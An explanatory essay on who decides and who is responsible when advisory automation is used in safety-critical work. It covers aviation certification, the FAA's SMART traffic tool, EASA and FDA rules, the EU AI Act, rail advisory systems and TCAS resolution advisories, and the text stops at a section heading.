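# Advisory automation in safety-critical work: who decides and who is responsible

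## What makes a system advisory, and what responsibility means

Advisory automation is equipment or software that gives a person information, a warning or a recommended action and leaves that person to act. Pilots, air traffic controllers, train drivers, motorists and doctors all work with it. The operator is the person who receives the advice and acts on it. Aviation rules often use "operator" to mean the airline, but an airline or a hospital is better called an organisation. In many of these settings, the rules treat the machine's output as advice and hold the operator responsible for what happens next. That allocation is easy to accept while the operator can tell good advice from bad, but harder to accept when the advice is wrong because of a fact that the machine had no data on and the operator didn't know.

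In an invented case, an airliner is two hours from its destination when a passenger collapses with chest pain. A program on a cockpit tablet ranks airports for an unplanned landing by flying time, weather, runway length and distance to a hospital. The captain diverts to the top-ranked airport and lands safely 25 minutes later. But the hospital beside it has closed its cardiac unit for the weekend, so the ambulance has to drive another 90 minutes, and the passenger dies on the way. Another airport, ten minutes' flying further on, has a staffed cardiac unit across the road. The program has no fault and its data are correct, but its database does not record whether hospital departments are open. The context of advice consists of facts like this, which affect whether the advice is right but which the system may be unable to sense or model.

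### Two uses of the word "advisory"

In the design rules for airliners, "advisory" is a degree of urgency. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts cockpit alerts into three ranks in *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022). A warning is for conditions that need the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response, and a caution is for conditions that need immediate awareness and a later response. An advisory, the lowest rank, is for conditions the crew should know of and may have to respond to later. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses. An advisory may be any colour except red or green. The FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), adds that an advisory normally needs to reach the crew through only one sense and should appear where they will look during a periodic scan.

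An advisory can also be a recommendation that someone else must act on, and this is the sense that bears on who decides. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, uses it in the international rules of the air. ICAO's *Annex 2* (2024) defines an airborne collision avoidance system as equipment that provides "advice to the pilot" about potentially conflicting aircraft, and "traffic avoidance advice" as a manoeuvre that a ground unit specifies to help a pilot avoid a collision. Neither definition implies low urgency.

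The two uses conflict in the resolution advisory, a cockpit instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed to avoid another aircraft. It is called an advisory, but pilots must obey it, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) gives it as an example of time-critical warning information, the most urgent kind. A red warning can also carry advice, since the FAA describes modern alerting systems as advising crews "of possible actions". An alert's rank determines how quickly the crew must look at it, but not who decides what to do. An advisory system is one that leaves the action to a person, however urgent its message.

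### Authority, ability, responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday speech, people use these five words interchangeably. Aviation lawyers and engineers have reason to distinguish them, because after an accident each word can apply to a different party. In 2023 the standards body ASTM drew definitions of three of them from US aviation regulations. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025) adopted those definitions for a NASA study of who would answer for aircraft that automatically keep a safe distance from one another.

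Authority is the power or right to give orders and make decisions. In the diversion it belonged to the captain, who could have ignored the tablet. Authority granted by a rule can differ from authority held in practice. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) cites the Airbus A320, whose flight computers keep the aircraft within set limits. The crew can override that protection only by turning some of those computers off, whereas the MD-11 and Boeing 777 have "soft" limits that the crew can exceed. The captain has the same formal authority in all three aircraft, but less authority in practice in the A320.

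Ability means having the information, time, skill and controls to bring an outcome about. The captain could have reached either airport, but he had no sign that the choice between them mattered. A member of the airline's ground staff could have found out by telephone in two minutes. Ability is the notion most easily left out of formal allocations. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, complained that designers ask people to supervise complex automation and step in when it goes wrong, often with an incomplete view of what it is doing.

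ASTM defines responsibility as the obligation to carry an assigned task to a successful conclusion, and responsibility goes closely with the authority to take the necessary action. Lacher and colleagues hold that people may delegate both authority and responsibility to a fully automated system. Pritchett holds that a person can delegate authority, and take it back, but can never delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Much of this apparent contradiction goes away once we distinguish responsibility for a task from responsibility for an outcome. The airline had given the program the task of comparing airports, but nobody had given it the duty to protect the passenger from avoidable harm, and it is hard to see what giving a program such a duty would mean. For advisory systems, the responsibility that matters is this duty towards an outcome, which a rule or a role assigns to someone.

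Accountability is the obligation to answer for an action that a responsible party took or failed to take. It may fall on someone who made no decision during the flight. The airline, for instance, would have to explain to the regulator why it chose this program and what it told its pilots about the gaps in the data. Lacher and colleagues argue that humans, individually or as an organisation, must ultimately be accountable, whatever they have delegated to machines. They also distinguish explicit accountability, which rests on law, regulation, stated policy or formal agreement, from implicit accountability, which people infer from training, procedure and common practice. In the automated scheme they study, developers would be implicitly accountable to the airline, to some degree, for how the system performs, and explicitly accountable to the regulator if the regulator certifies it. They see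 little ambiguity about accountability as long as humans make the final decisions. That is convincing for the captain, whose position the regulations spell out, but less convincing for whoever decided that the database needed no entry for hospital departments.

Liability is a legal consequence for an outcome. Lacher and colleagues use the word to mean the obligation to pay a claim for injury or damage, and they point out that it is determined by tort law (the law of civil wrongs) rather than aviation regulations. Liability can also be criminal. In the invented case, a court might order the software company to compensate the family, although nobody at the company had authority over the flight. It might also find that the captain did everything a careful pilot could. In that case, the captain would have had the authority and the responsibility, ground staff the ability, and the software company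 the liability, while the airline would have had to answer to the regulator.

### Where advice ends and action begins

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard, defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. This definition covers both a program that ranks airports and one that flies an aircraft to them. The usual way to tell such systems apart is a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Later authors have reworded the scale many times. The version below follows the National Research Council, which took it from a 1987 publication by Sheridan. The right-hand column, added here, shows who carries out the action.

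| Level | What the computer does | Who carries out the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Human |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Human |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Human |
| 4 | Suggests one | Human |
| 5 | Executes its suggestion if the human approves | Computer, after approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then executes | Computer, unless the human objects |
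| 7 | Executes, then always informs the human | Computer |
| 8 | Executes, then informs the human on request | Computer |
| 9 | Executes, then informs the human if it so decides | Computer |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the human | Computer |

Level 4 is the highest level at which a system only advises. The diversion program was at this level because it proposed an airport and left the captain to turn the aircraft. If one tap on the screen had sent the new route to the autopilot, the system would have been at level 5, where a person still decides but the system carries out the decision. At level 6, the aircraft would have turned by itself after, say, a minute without an objection. The step from level 5 to level 6 is the bigger change because silence then counts as consent, and a captain busy with the radio and the cabin crew could authorise a diversion by not looking at the screen.

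In practice, the boundary around level 5 is unclear. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, give a different version of level 4, in which the computer selects an action and the human chooses whether to perform it. That already makes the human's part look more like approval than choice. SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, places the decision support tools that were appearing at controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5, so its "support" includes tools that act once the controller agrees. The label is therefore not enough to tell what happens after the operator agrees.

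Another limitation of the scale is that it ranks only ways of choosing and executing an action, so an alarm that proposes no action has no obvious place on it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A conflict alert, which warns a controller that two aircraft are predicted to come too close, automates the first two stages. The diversion program also automated most of the third. A system can therefore be highly automated in the first three stages and still be advisory, as long as a person carries out the action.

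The stages also show that the invented case went wrong during information acquisition. The analysis and ranking worked correctly on the incomplete information, and the captain received a finished recommendation with no sign that anything was missing. A bare list of airports, at level 2, would have relied on the same incomplete information, but the captain would at least have had to compare the airports and might have had a reason to ask someone.

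The models are weaker at predicting what people will do, such as whether he would have asked. Parasuraman and his co-authors themselves wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher, Kaber, went further and agreed with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The scale and the stages are best read as descriptions of what a design leaves to the operator, not as predictions of what the operator will do with it.

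The two models also do not assign responsibility. *Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) treats control, authority and responsibility as separately transferable between human and machine, and describes seven kinds of collaboration by how the three are divided. The user keeps all three when the machine is a tool, and shares authority and responsibility with it when the two are partners. This is a useful description of working relationships, but in a regulated industry, an engineer who raises a system from level 4 to level 6 transfers the action and part of the practical authority, while the legal duty stays where it was until someone rewrites the rule.

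### The pilot in command

Section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and ... the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the operating rules as far as the emergency demands, but must then send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. The section thus covers responsibility, authority and a limited form of accountability. It does not address ability, and it makes no exception for a pilot who lacked a relevant fact.

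The international rule is similar. Under ICAO's Annex 2, the pilot in command is responsible for operating the aircraft in accordance with the rules of the air, "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a pilot who hands the flying to a colleague or an autopilot keeps that responsibility. Annex 2 also gives the pilot in command final authority over the disposition of the aircraft, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats that sentence word for word. The same principle applies to advice, since nothing in Annex 2's rules relieves the pilot of the responsibility to take whatever action will best avert a collision, including manoeuvres based on resolution advisories.

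Annex 2 sets some requirements for what the pilot knows. Before a flight, the pilot in command must become familiar with all available information appropriate to the operation. For flights under instrument rules or away from the home airfield, this includes weather reports and an alternative plan in case the flight cannot finish as intended. The captain in the invented case could have done all this conscientiously and still known nothing about a cardiac unit.

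An airline also has authority over a flight, even though the captain has final authority. For scheduled international flights by US airlines, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) makes the airline responsible for operational control, meaning authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. The same regulations make the captain of an airliner responsible for the safety of the aircraft and the people and cargo on board. An airline that supplies a diversion program, and so shapes the captain's decision, is therefore exercising its own responsibility, which the captain's final authority does not remove.

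ICAO defines the purpose of air traffic control as preventing collisions and keeping traffic flowing in an orderly way. A controller is therefore responsible for separation across many flights, but not for the whole conduct of any one flight. Controllers issue clearances that pilots carry out, so when a ground system gives a controller wrong advice, the person who acts on it is not the person flying the aircraft.

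## How rules label a system as advice, and what the label changes

The regulations described so far define what a pilot is responsible for, whatever the quality of the advice. Other rules govern the equipment, and under them the label "advisory" can affect how carefully a system is built. Engineers first estimate how much harm a failure would do, which depends on how they expect the operator to respond. If they assume the operator will notice and reject wrong advice, they rate the failure as less serious, and the developer may then build the system to a lower standard.

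### How an assumption about the operator lowers the standard

In aircraft certification, engineers list the ways a system can fail and sort them by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA explains the method in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses nearly the same method. The class of a failure determines how rare it has to be and the level of design assurance, meaning how rigorous development and testing must be. For software, developers usually follow DO-178C, a five-level standard from the US body RTCA.

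| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety | No target | E | 0 |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (EASA's figure) | D | 26 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
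| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |

The probabilities apply to equipment that breaks. A programming mistake is there from the first day, so it has no failure rate in that sense, and developers work through a list of objectives instead. The list grows most between levels D and C. At level D, the tests only have to show that the software meets its high-level requirements, while at level C they have to run every statement in the program at least once.

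Whether an advisory system meets its safety target can depend heavily on how often the operator rejects bad advice. Suppose that a system gives dangerously wrong advice once in 10 million flight hours, and that following the advice would destroy the aircraft. If crews reject the wrong advice 99 times in 100, the system causes one loss in a billion hours and meets the target for catastrophic failures. If they reject it only half the time, it causes one loss in 20 million hours, which is 50 times the target rate.

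Engineers do not normally do this calculation, because the FAA considers numerical estimates of crew error unfeasible. They judge whether the crew will get a clear indication of the problem, recognise it and have a reasonable chance of dealing with it in time. Their answer is more or less a yes or a no, and it could be yes both for a crew that catches nearly all wrong advice and for one that catches half of it, even though researchers have measured such rates in experiments.

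The terrain awareness and warning system, a certified product on most airliners, shows how the classes work. It compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and sounds a spoken alert, such as "pull up", when the aircraft is getting too close. The pilot then flies the escape manoeuvre. Hitting a mountain is catastrophic, but the FAA's technical standard for the equipment, TSO-C151, puts the system's own failures in lower classes. For the types that airliners carry, a false warning is a major failure, and so is losing the warning function without the crew knowing, though the loss is minor if they do know. The major failures lead to a target of 1 in 100,000 and software level C.

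These ratings are reasonable because crews have other ways of avoiding terrain, including charts, minimum altitudes and the controller. FAA guidance also calls for a statement in the flight manual that crews must not navigate by the system. An accident then requires the crew to lose track of where they are and the system to give no warning on the same flight. This argument depends on the two failures being independent, so it gets weaker if crews, after years of reliable warnings, start to treat silence as a sign that the ground is far away.

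The diversion program in the invented case would probably have been easier to approve. It ran on a tablet, and the FAA's guidance on such devices (AC 120-76D, 2017) allows only applications whose failure would have a minor effect or none, so developers have a reason to describe the output as something the crew will check. But even the strictest class would not have saved the passenger, because the program did not fail and these classes apply only to failures.

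In *ATM Automation* (2016), its guidance on air traffic management equipment, the UK Civil Aviation Authority warns that a safety argument may be unsound if it assumes that users will detect corrupt information. People who work with very reliable equipment rarely see errors and get less practice in spotting them, so improving a system can weaken the human check on it. Where safety depends on a person stepping in, the regulator wants evidence that this is realistic for the "limiting user", meaning the least able user. It also says that controllers should not be blamed for reasonable decisions based on wrong but credible information, and it makes the organisation providing the service responsible for the quality of that information.

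That is guidance, not law. A workshop of the regulator and industry had concluded in 2014 that the subject needed no new regulation. According to the same guidance, an advisory system that offers solutions can become "a decision maker by proxy" as workload rises and trust grows, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

### SMART and the flow of air traffic

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using software called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) around the three main airports serving Washington. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, builds it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. SMART takes in about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, and predicts where traffic will exceed what the airspace can handle. It then recommends different routes or departure times. Davis writes in *What is the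 SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI.

A recommendation passes through several people before it reaches an aircraft. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington study the output and forward recommendations to the national Command Center in Virginia, which sends them to individual air traffic control facilities. The managers there decide whether to use them. An airline can also decline a new route, and its flight dispatchers, who plan flights with the pilots from the ground, would handle the request.

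Everyone promoting SMART has stressed this chain. Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision", and he called the human user the decider and the judge. Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, has called the software "dumb AI", according to Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. The controllers' union told Texas Public Radio, in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), that it could not comment on SMART's effect on controllers because it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing it. Users' absence from the design matters if the system's safety depends on them, and the UK guidance calls for users to take part at every stage.

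The best argument for treating SMART as advice is that it supports managing the flow of traffic rather than separating aircraft. Managing flow means adjusting how many aircraft arrive in a piece of airspace and when, often hours ahead, whereas a controller may have minutes or less to keep particular aircraft apart. A poor flow decision normally wastes time and fuel, and a controller can still prevent a collision, but there may be no one to correct a poor separation decision. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) also describes flow planning up to seven days ahead, which gives people ample time to review automated recommendations.

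But the two tasks are connected, because the number of aircraft an area can take depends largely on how many its controller can monitor. If SMART underestimated traffic in one area, the controller there could have too many aircraft to separate at once, without ever having seen the recommendation. Official descriptions of SMART's role are also not quite consistent. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart and adds that "SMART helps them do that". A tool that helps with separation can also hinder it, so a safety assessment should cover SMART's effect on separation even though no controller takes orders from the software.

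So far, the public evidence is mostly about efficiency. The FAA credits SMART with saving an average of about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each of the first 180 flights it helped to reroute. Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that FAA facilities around Atlanta had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations (*Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026). The eight refusals suggest that local managers do sometimes reject the advice. The 86 per cent acceptance rate is harder to interpret, because managers could have reached it by carefully checking good advice or by approving nearly everything.

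The Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published a letter of 9 October in which more than two dozen members of Congress asked what weight staff should give a recommendation from the AI tool, whether staff can override one after local managers have accepted it, and whether the FAA had completed and signed a safety risk document before the tool's launch. April McClain Delaney, one of the letter's leaders, asked the FAA to "explain who is accountable when something goes wrong", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

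The letter also raised the question of how to classify SMART, which affects the safeguards it needs. A memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21 (2025), lists AI in traffic control systems among the uses that federal agencies should presume to be "high-impact". High-impact AI needs testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and training for its operators. The memorandum's general test is whether an AI system's output serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. Having people review SMART's advice does not by itself put it outside the category, because reviewed advice can still be a principal basis for a decision.

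The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national rollout. The FAA announced the extension to all 22 of its en route control centres on 10 November, 50 days after the launch. Officials say that testing, training and assessments came first. AVweb noted that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. Ryan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* on 24 November that House Democrats were still asking for details.

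### EASA's levels of AI

In issue 2 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), EASA sorts AI systems by what they do and how much authority the user keeps, rather than simply dividing them into advice and control.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
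| 1B: cognitive assistance | Helps the user to choose a decision or action | Full |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out decisions and actions as the user directs | Full |
| 2B: collaboration | Decides and acts while the user supervises | Partial |
| 3A: advanced automation with safeguards | Decides and acts, and alerts the user when intervention may be necessary | Limited |
| 3B: advanced automation without supervision | Decides and acts alone | None |

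Level 1 is assistance, level 2 is human-AI teaming and level 3 is advanced automation. A cockpit program that displayed the weather at possible diversion airports would be level 1A, and one that ranked the airports would be level 1B. If the captain chose an airport and told the program to enter the route and fly it, the program would be level 2A. At level 2B, the captain and the program would work on the diversion together and reassign tasks between them as the situation changed, so the program could take some steps without waiting for an order.

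The most important boundary for advisory systems is between 1B and 2A, where the machine starts to carry out the action. EASA's authority column does not change until 2B, because a user who directs each action still has full authority. The column is defensible as a description of who may decide, but it does not measure how easily the user can exercise that power. A captain has "full" authority under the scheme whether they have 20 minutes to compare airports or 20 seconds.

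EASA's requirements for a developer grow with both the AI level and the severity of a failure, so a level 1 system, though labelled advisory, can still face strict requirements if wrong information from it could cause an accident. EASA also sets objectives for how people work with the system, such as explanations suited to the user's task.

In November 2025, EASA proposed a regulatory version of this approach in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal covers level 1 (assistance) and level 2 (teaming), and leaves advanced automation for later work. The notice was open for consultation until February 2026 and set no binding requirements. It provides a general framework that EASA intends to apply to particular fields of aviation through further rules.

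### Decision support that doctors can check

In American medicine, the label can decide whether a regulator examines the software at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional to choose a diagnosis or treatment. To qualify, a program has to meet four criteria:

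1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on the recommendation.

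The fourth criterion requires that the doctor be able to reach a decision without simply accepting the program's recommendation, so it is not enough for a developer to state that the doctor makes the final decision. In its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA recommends that developers explain the program's purpose, the patients it suits, its logic or method, and the evidence that it works. The FDA also recommends that they show relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unusual data.

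If a program recommending an antibiotic displays only the drug's name, the doctor can accept or refuse the advice but has little to review. If it also displays the guideline it used, the patient's kidney function and a notice that the record contains no allergy information, the doctor can compare the advice with the evidence and ask the patient about allergies. The captain in the invented diversion had no such notice about hospital departments. Of the tests in this section, the FDA's comes closest to assessing what the operator can know.

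Even so, a doctor who can review the basis of a recommendation may not do so. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a different way to encourage checking, in a tool called GridOptions that supports engineers in the control room of an electricity network. It offers a range of options, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. The engineers have to compare the options, which should make it harder to follow the tool's advice out of habit.

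In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the third criterion as covering software that offers a list of options, but not software that gives one specific answer. The January 2026 revision relaxed this. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria. This is sensible, since a developer should not have to invent bad alternatives to fill a list. But the software now rules out the alternatives, and a doctor who disagrees will have to find them elsewhere.

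Urgent advice gets stricter treatment. A program that warns of a stroke or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may give a doctor only minutes to respond. In 2022, the FDA used the third criterion to exclude support for time-critical decisions from the exemption, partly because people under time pressure are more likely to follow a machine without question. The 2026 revision kept the exclusion but based it on the fourth criterion, because a professional who has to act at once is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The fourth criterion is a better basis, since the lack of time to check urgent advice is a problem whether the software gives a single answer or a list. Hospitals can still use such software, but the FDA regulates it as a device.

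### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) uses influence on a decision as its test. The Act lists areas in which AI is normally "high-risk", including recruitment, access to essential services and the safety of road traffic and electricity supply. Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A developer can use the exemption if the system does one of the following:

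- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless there is proper human review
- prepares material for an assessment that a person will make.

The Act always treats a system that profiles people as high-risk, and this covers much ordinary advice. A program that ranks job applicants leaves the hiring to a manager, but it profiles the applicants and materially influences who gets an interview. A program that converts their application forms into a standard layout, however, has only a narrow procedural task. A human makes the decision in both cases, so having a human decide does not distinguish them. The weak point is that developers assess their own systems. They must document why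 a system is not high-risk before anyone has seen how much weight its users give to it.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. It specifically mentions automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice too readily) and systems that give recommendations for people to decide on. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover much of what the pilot-in-command rule leaves out, because they require ability as well as formal power.

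These rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed areas and from August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. An amending law has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act leaves most requirements for AI in certified aviation products to aviation law, so the ideas in Article 14 will apply in the cockpit mainly through EASA's rules. The exemption in Article 6(3) covers only the listed areas, so it does not apply to these products.

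### Driver advisory systems on the railway

In rail, the design around driver advisory systems strongly supports the advisory label. A driver advisory system is a display in the cab that recommends a speed or shows the driver when to coast. It uses the timetable, the gradients and the train's characteristics to work out how to arrive on time with less energy. A simple version works from the planned timetable, while a connected version also receives updates from the traffic control centre.

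The driver has to obey the signals whatever the display recommends. Suppose a simple system advises 120 kilometres an hour because the timetable shows a clear track ahead, but a broken-down train is blocking the line. The advisory system has no information about the blockage, but the signalling detects that the section of track is occupied and shows the driver a red signal. On many lines, a separate train protection system also applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. The bad advice then wastes some energy and a few minutes.

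Here the safety case requires the driver only to follow a fixed rule of priority, not to notice when the advice is wrong. The equipment that enforces the rule has information that the advisory system lacks. This protection is less complete on some lines than on others, and a display can draw a driver's eyes away from the track at a bad moment. But on a well-protected line, engineers can justify a modest standard for the advisory software without optimistic assumptions about the driver's judgement.

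### Wording, design and use

These schemes differ on what makes a system advisory, and the diversion program is a convenient way to compare them. Judged by wording, the program is plainly advisory, because its manual could state that the captain makes the final decision and nobody would dispute that. Much of the public case for SMART has relied on wording in this way. Wording also matters in the American and European tests, because both start from the developer's intended use, which regulators look for in manuals and marketing. Wording is the easiest evidence to supply, since a company can add a sentence to a manual without changing the software.

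A design test would check whether the program can send a route to the autopilot. It cannot, so EASA's scheme would place it at level 1B, where the captain has full authority. An inspector can confirm this by examining the equipment, which makes design tests hard to evade. A railway engineer would also ask whether anything independent would stop the captain from following bad advice. Something might if the advice led toward terrain or another aircraft, but nothing would if it led to a closed cardiac unit.

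The FDA's fourth criterion considers both how a system is designed and how it is used. If the FDA's reasoning applied in the cockpit, the program would do poorly on this criterion, because it gave the captain no way to review the part of the ranking that mattered. Even if it had, the captain might not have had time for a review while flying the aircraft with a sick passenger aboard.

The budget office's "principal basis" test and the AI Act's "materially influencing" test depend only on use, so here they would depend on how captains actually treat the program. If captains nearly always fly to the top-ranked airport, it is hard to argue that the ranking has no material influence, however the manual describes it. Aircraft safety assessment also depends on use, because it makes an assumption about how the crew will respond. Evidence of actual use is the most relevant and the hardest to obtain,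 because the developer or regulator has to classify the system before anyone has used it in service. They therefore have to predict the operator's behaviour, and the developer usually benefits from a favourable prediction.

Records of the system in use can correct that prediction. In their letter about SMART, the members of Congress asked whether the FAA logs each recommendation and whether staff accepted or overrode it. Such a log would be more useful if it also recorded how long the reviewer took, what other information they consulted, and whether the recommendation turned out to be right. The FAA could then see whether managers reject bad recommendations more often than good ones, which it cannot tell from the figure of 50 out of 58.

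## Collision-avoidance advisories that pilots must obey

A pilot who never rejects a resolution advisory (RA) is doing what the rules require, whereas a traffic manager who never rejected a recommendation from SMART would look careless. RAs come from the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which airliners must carry. ICAO's general name for such equipment is airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). It is a last resort for the rare occasions when nothing else has kept two aircraft apart. The crew still flies the aircraft but has very little say in whether to follow an RA.

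### How TCAS II works

An airliner's transponder is a radio that answers queries from ground radar with the aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS II queries the transponders of nearby aircraft directly, so it needs no ground equipment. It uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, direction and height. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of a collision described below, gives the system's range as up to 40 nautical miles ahead and 15 behind. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder.

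TCAS II then estimates how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest together. This time, called tau, is roughly the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed. Time is a better trigger than distance because two airliners ten miles apart may be about to meet head-on or may be flying the same way at nearly the same speed. The system also checks height, and alerts only if the vertical gap is small or soon will be.

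Above 20,000 feet, a traffic advisory (TA) comes when tau falls below 48 seconds. A recorded voice says "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns amber. The crew should look for the aircraft and prepare for an RA, but should not manoeuvre yet, because the displayed direction is too imprecise and the other crew would not know what the first crew was doing.

The RA follows at 35 seconds, or at as little as 15 seconds at low altitude. It always concerns vertical speed, never a turn. For instance, a voice says "climb, climb", and a green arc on an instrument shows the vertical speeds that will avoid the other aircraft, usually starting at 1,500 feet a minute. Other RAs require the crew to level off, or forbid them to climb or descend faster than a certain rate.

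If both aircraft have TCAS II, the units exchange messages and choose opposite directions, so one crew climbs and the other descends. Each unit recalculates every second. It can strengthen an RA to a climb or descent rate of 2,500 feet a minute, weaken it once the gap is large enough, or reverse it from a climb to a descent if the other aircraft does something unexpected. When the danger has passed, the crew hears "clear of conflict" and returns to the altitude the controller assigned.

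Close to the ground, descending could be more dangerous than the other aircraft. TCAS II therefore issues no descend RA below about 1,100 feet above the ground and no RA at all below about 1,000 feet. The 1,000-foot limit applied to the airliner in the 2025 Washington collision. These heights come from training material attached to ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to its member states. Below about 500 feet, TCAS II also gives no spoken alerts, so a crew could miss a TA unless they looked at the display.

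### An encounter in numbers

Suppose two airliners are flying straight at each other at 33,000 feet, each at 450 knots, so the distance between them shrinks by one nautical mile every four seconds. The crews get a traffic advisory (TA) when they are 12 nautical miles apart and a resolution advisory (RA) at 8.75. One crew's RA is to climb and the other's is to descend.

The designers of TCAS II assumed that the pilot would react within five seconds and then change the vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), by IATA (the airlines' trade association) and EUROCONTROL (which coordinates air traffic management in Europe), sets out this standard response. At 0.25 g, it takes 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute, which is 25 feet a second.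 The aircraft moves about 40 feet in that time and about 670 feet in the next 26.9 seconds, for a total of about 710 feet in 30 seconds.

| Crew with the climb RA | Crew with the descend RA | Vertical gap at closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs as assumed | Descends as assumed | 1,420 feet |
| Climbs as assumed | Stays level | 710 feet |
| Climbs ten seconds late | Stays level | 460 feet |
| Descends at the same rate | Descends as assumed | 0 feet |

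These figures assume that neither RA changes. In practice, TCAS II would weaken the RAs if both crews responded well, and it might strengthen or reverse one if they did not. At this height it aims for a gap of about 700 feet, which a prompt response from one crew is just enough to achieve.

The last row shows why a crew must never fly against an RA. If the other aircraft had stayed level, descending would have been as good as climbing. Descending leads to a collision here only because the other crew is obeying its own RA. An RA is like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, where neither side is safer in itself but everyone has to choose the same one. Not responding to an RA also puts the other aircraft at risk. According to ICAO's training material, it leaves that aircraft less protected than if the crew's own aircraft had carried no ACAS, because the other aircraft's ACAS has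 already limited its choices to manoeuvres compatible with the RA.

### Japan in 2001 and Überlingen in 2002

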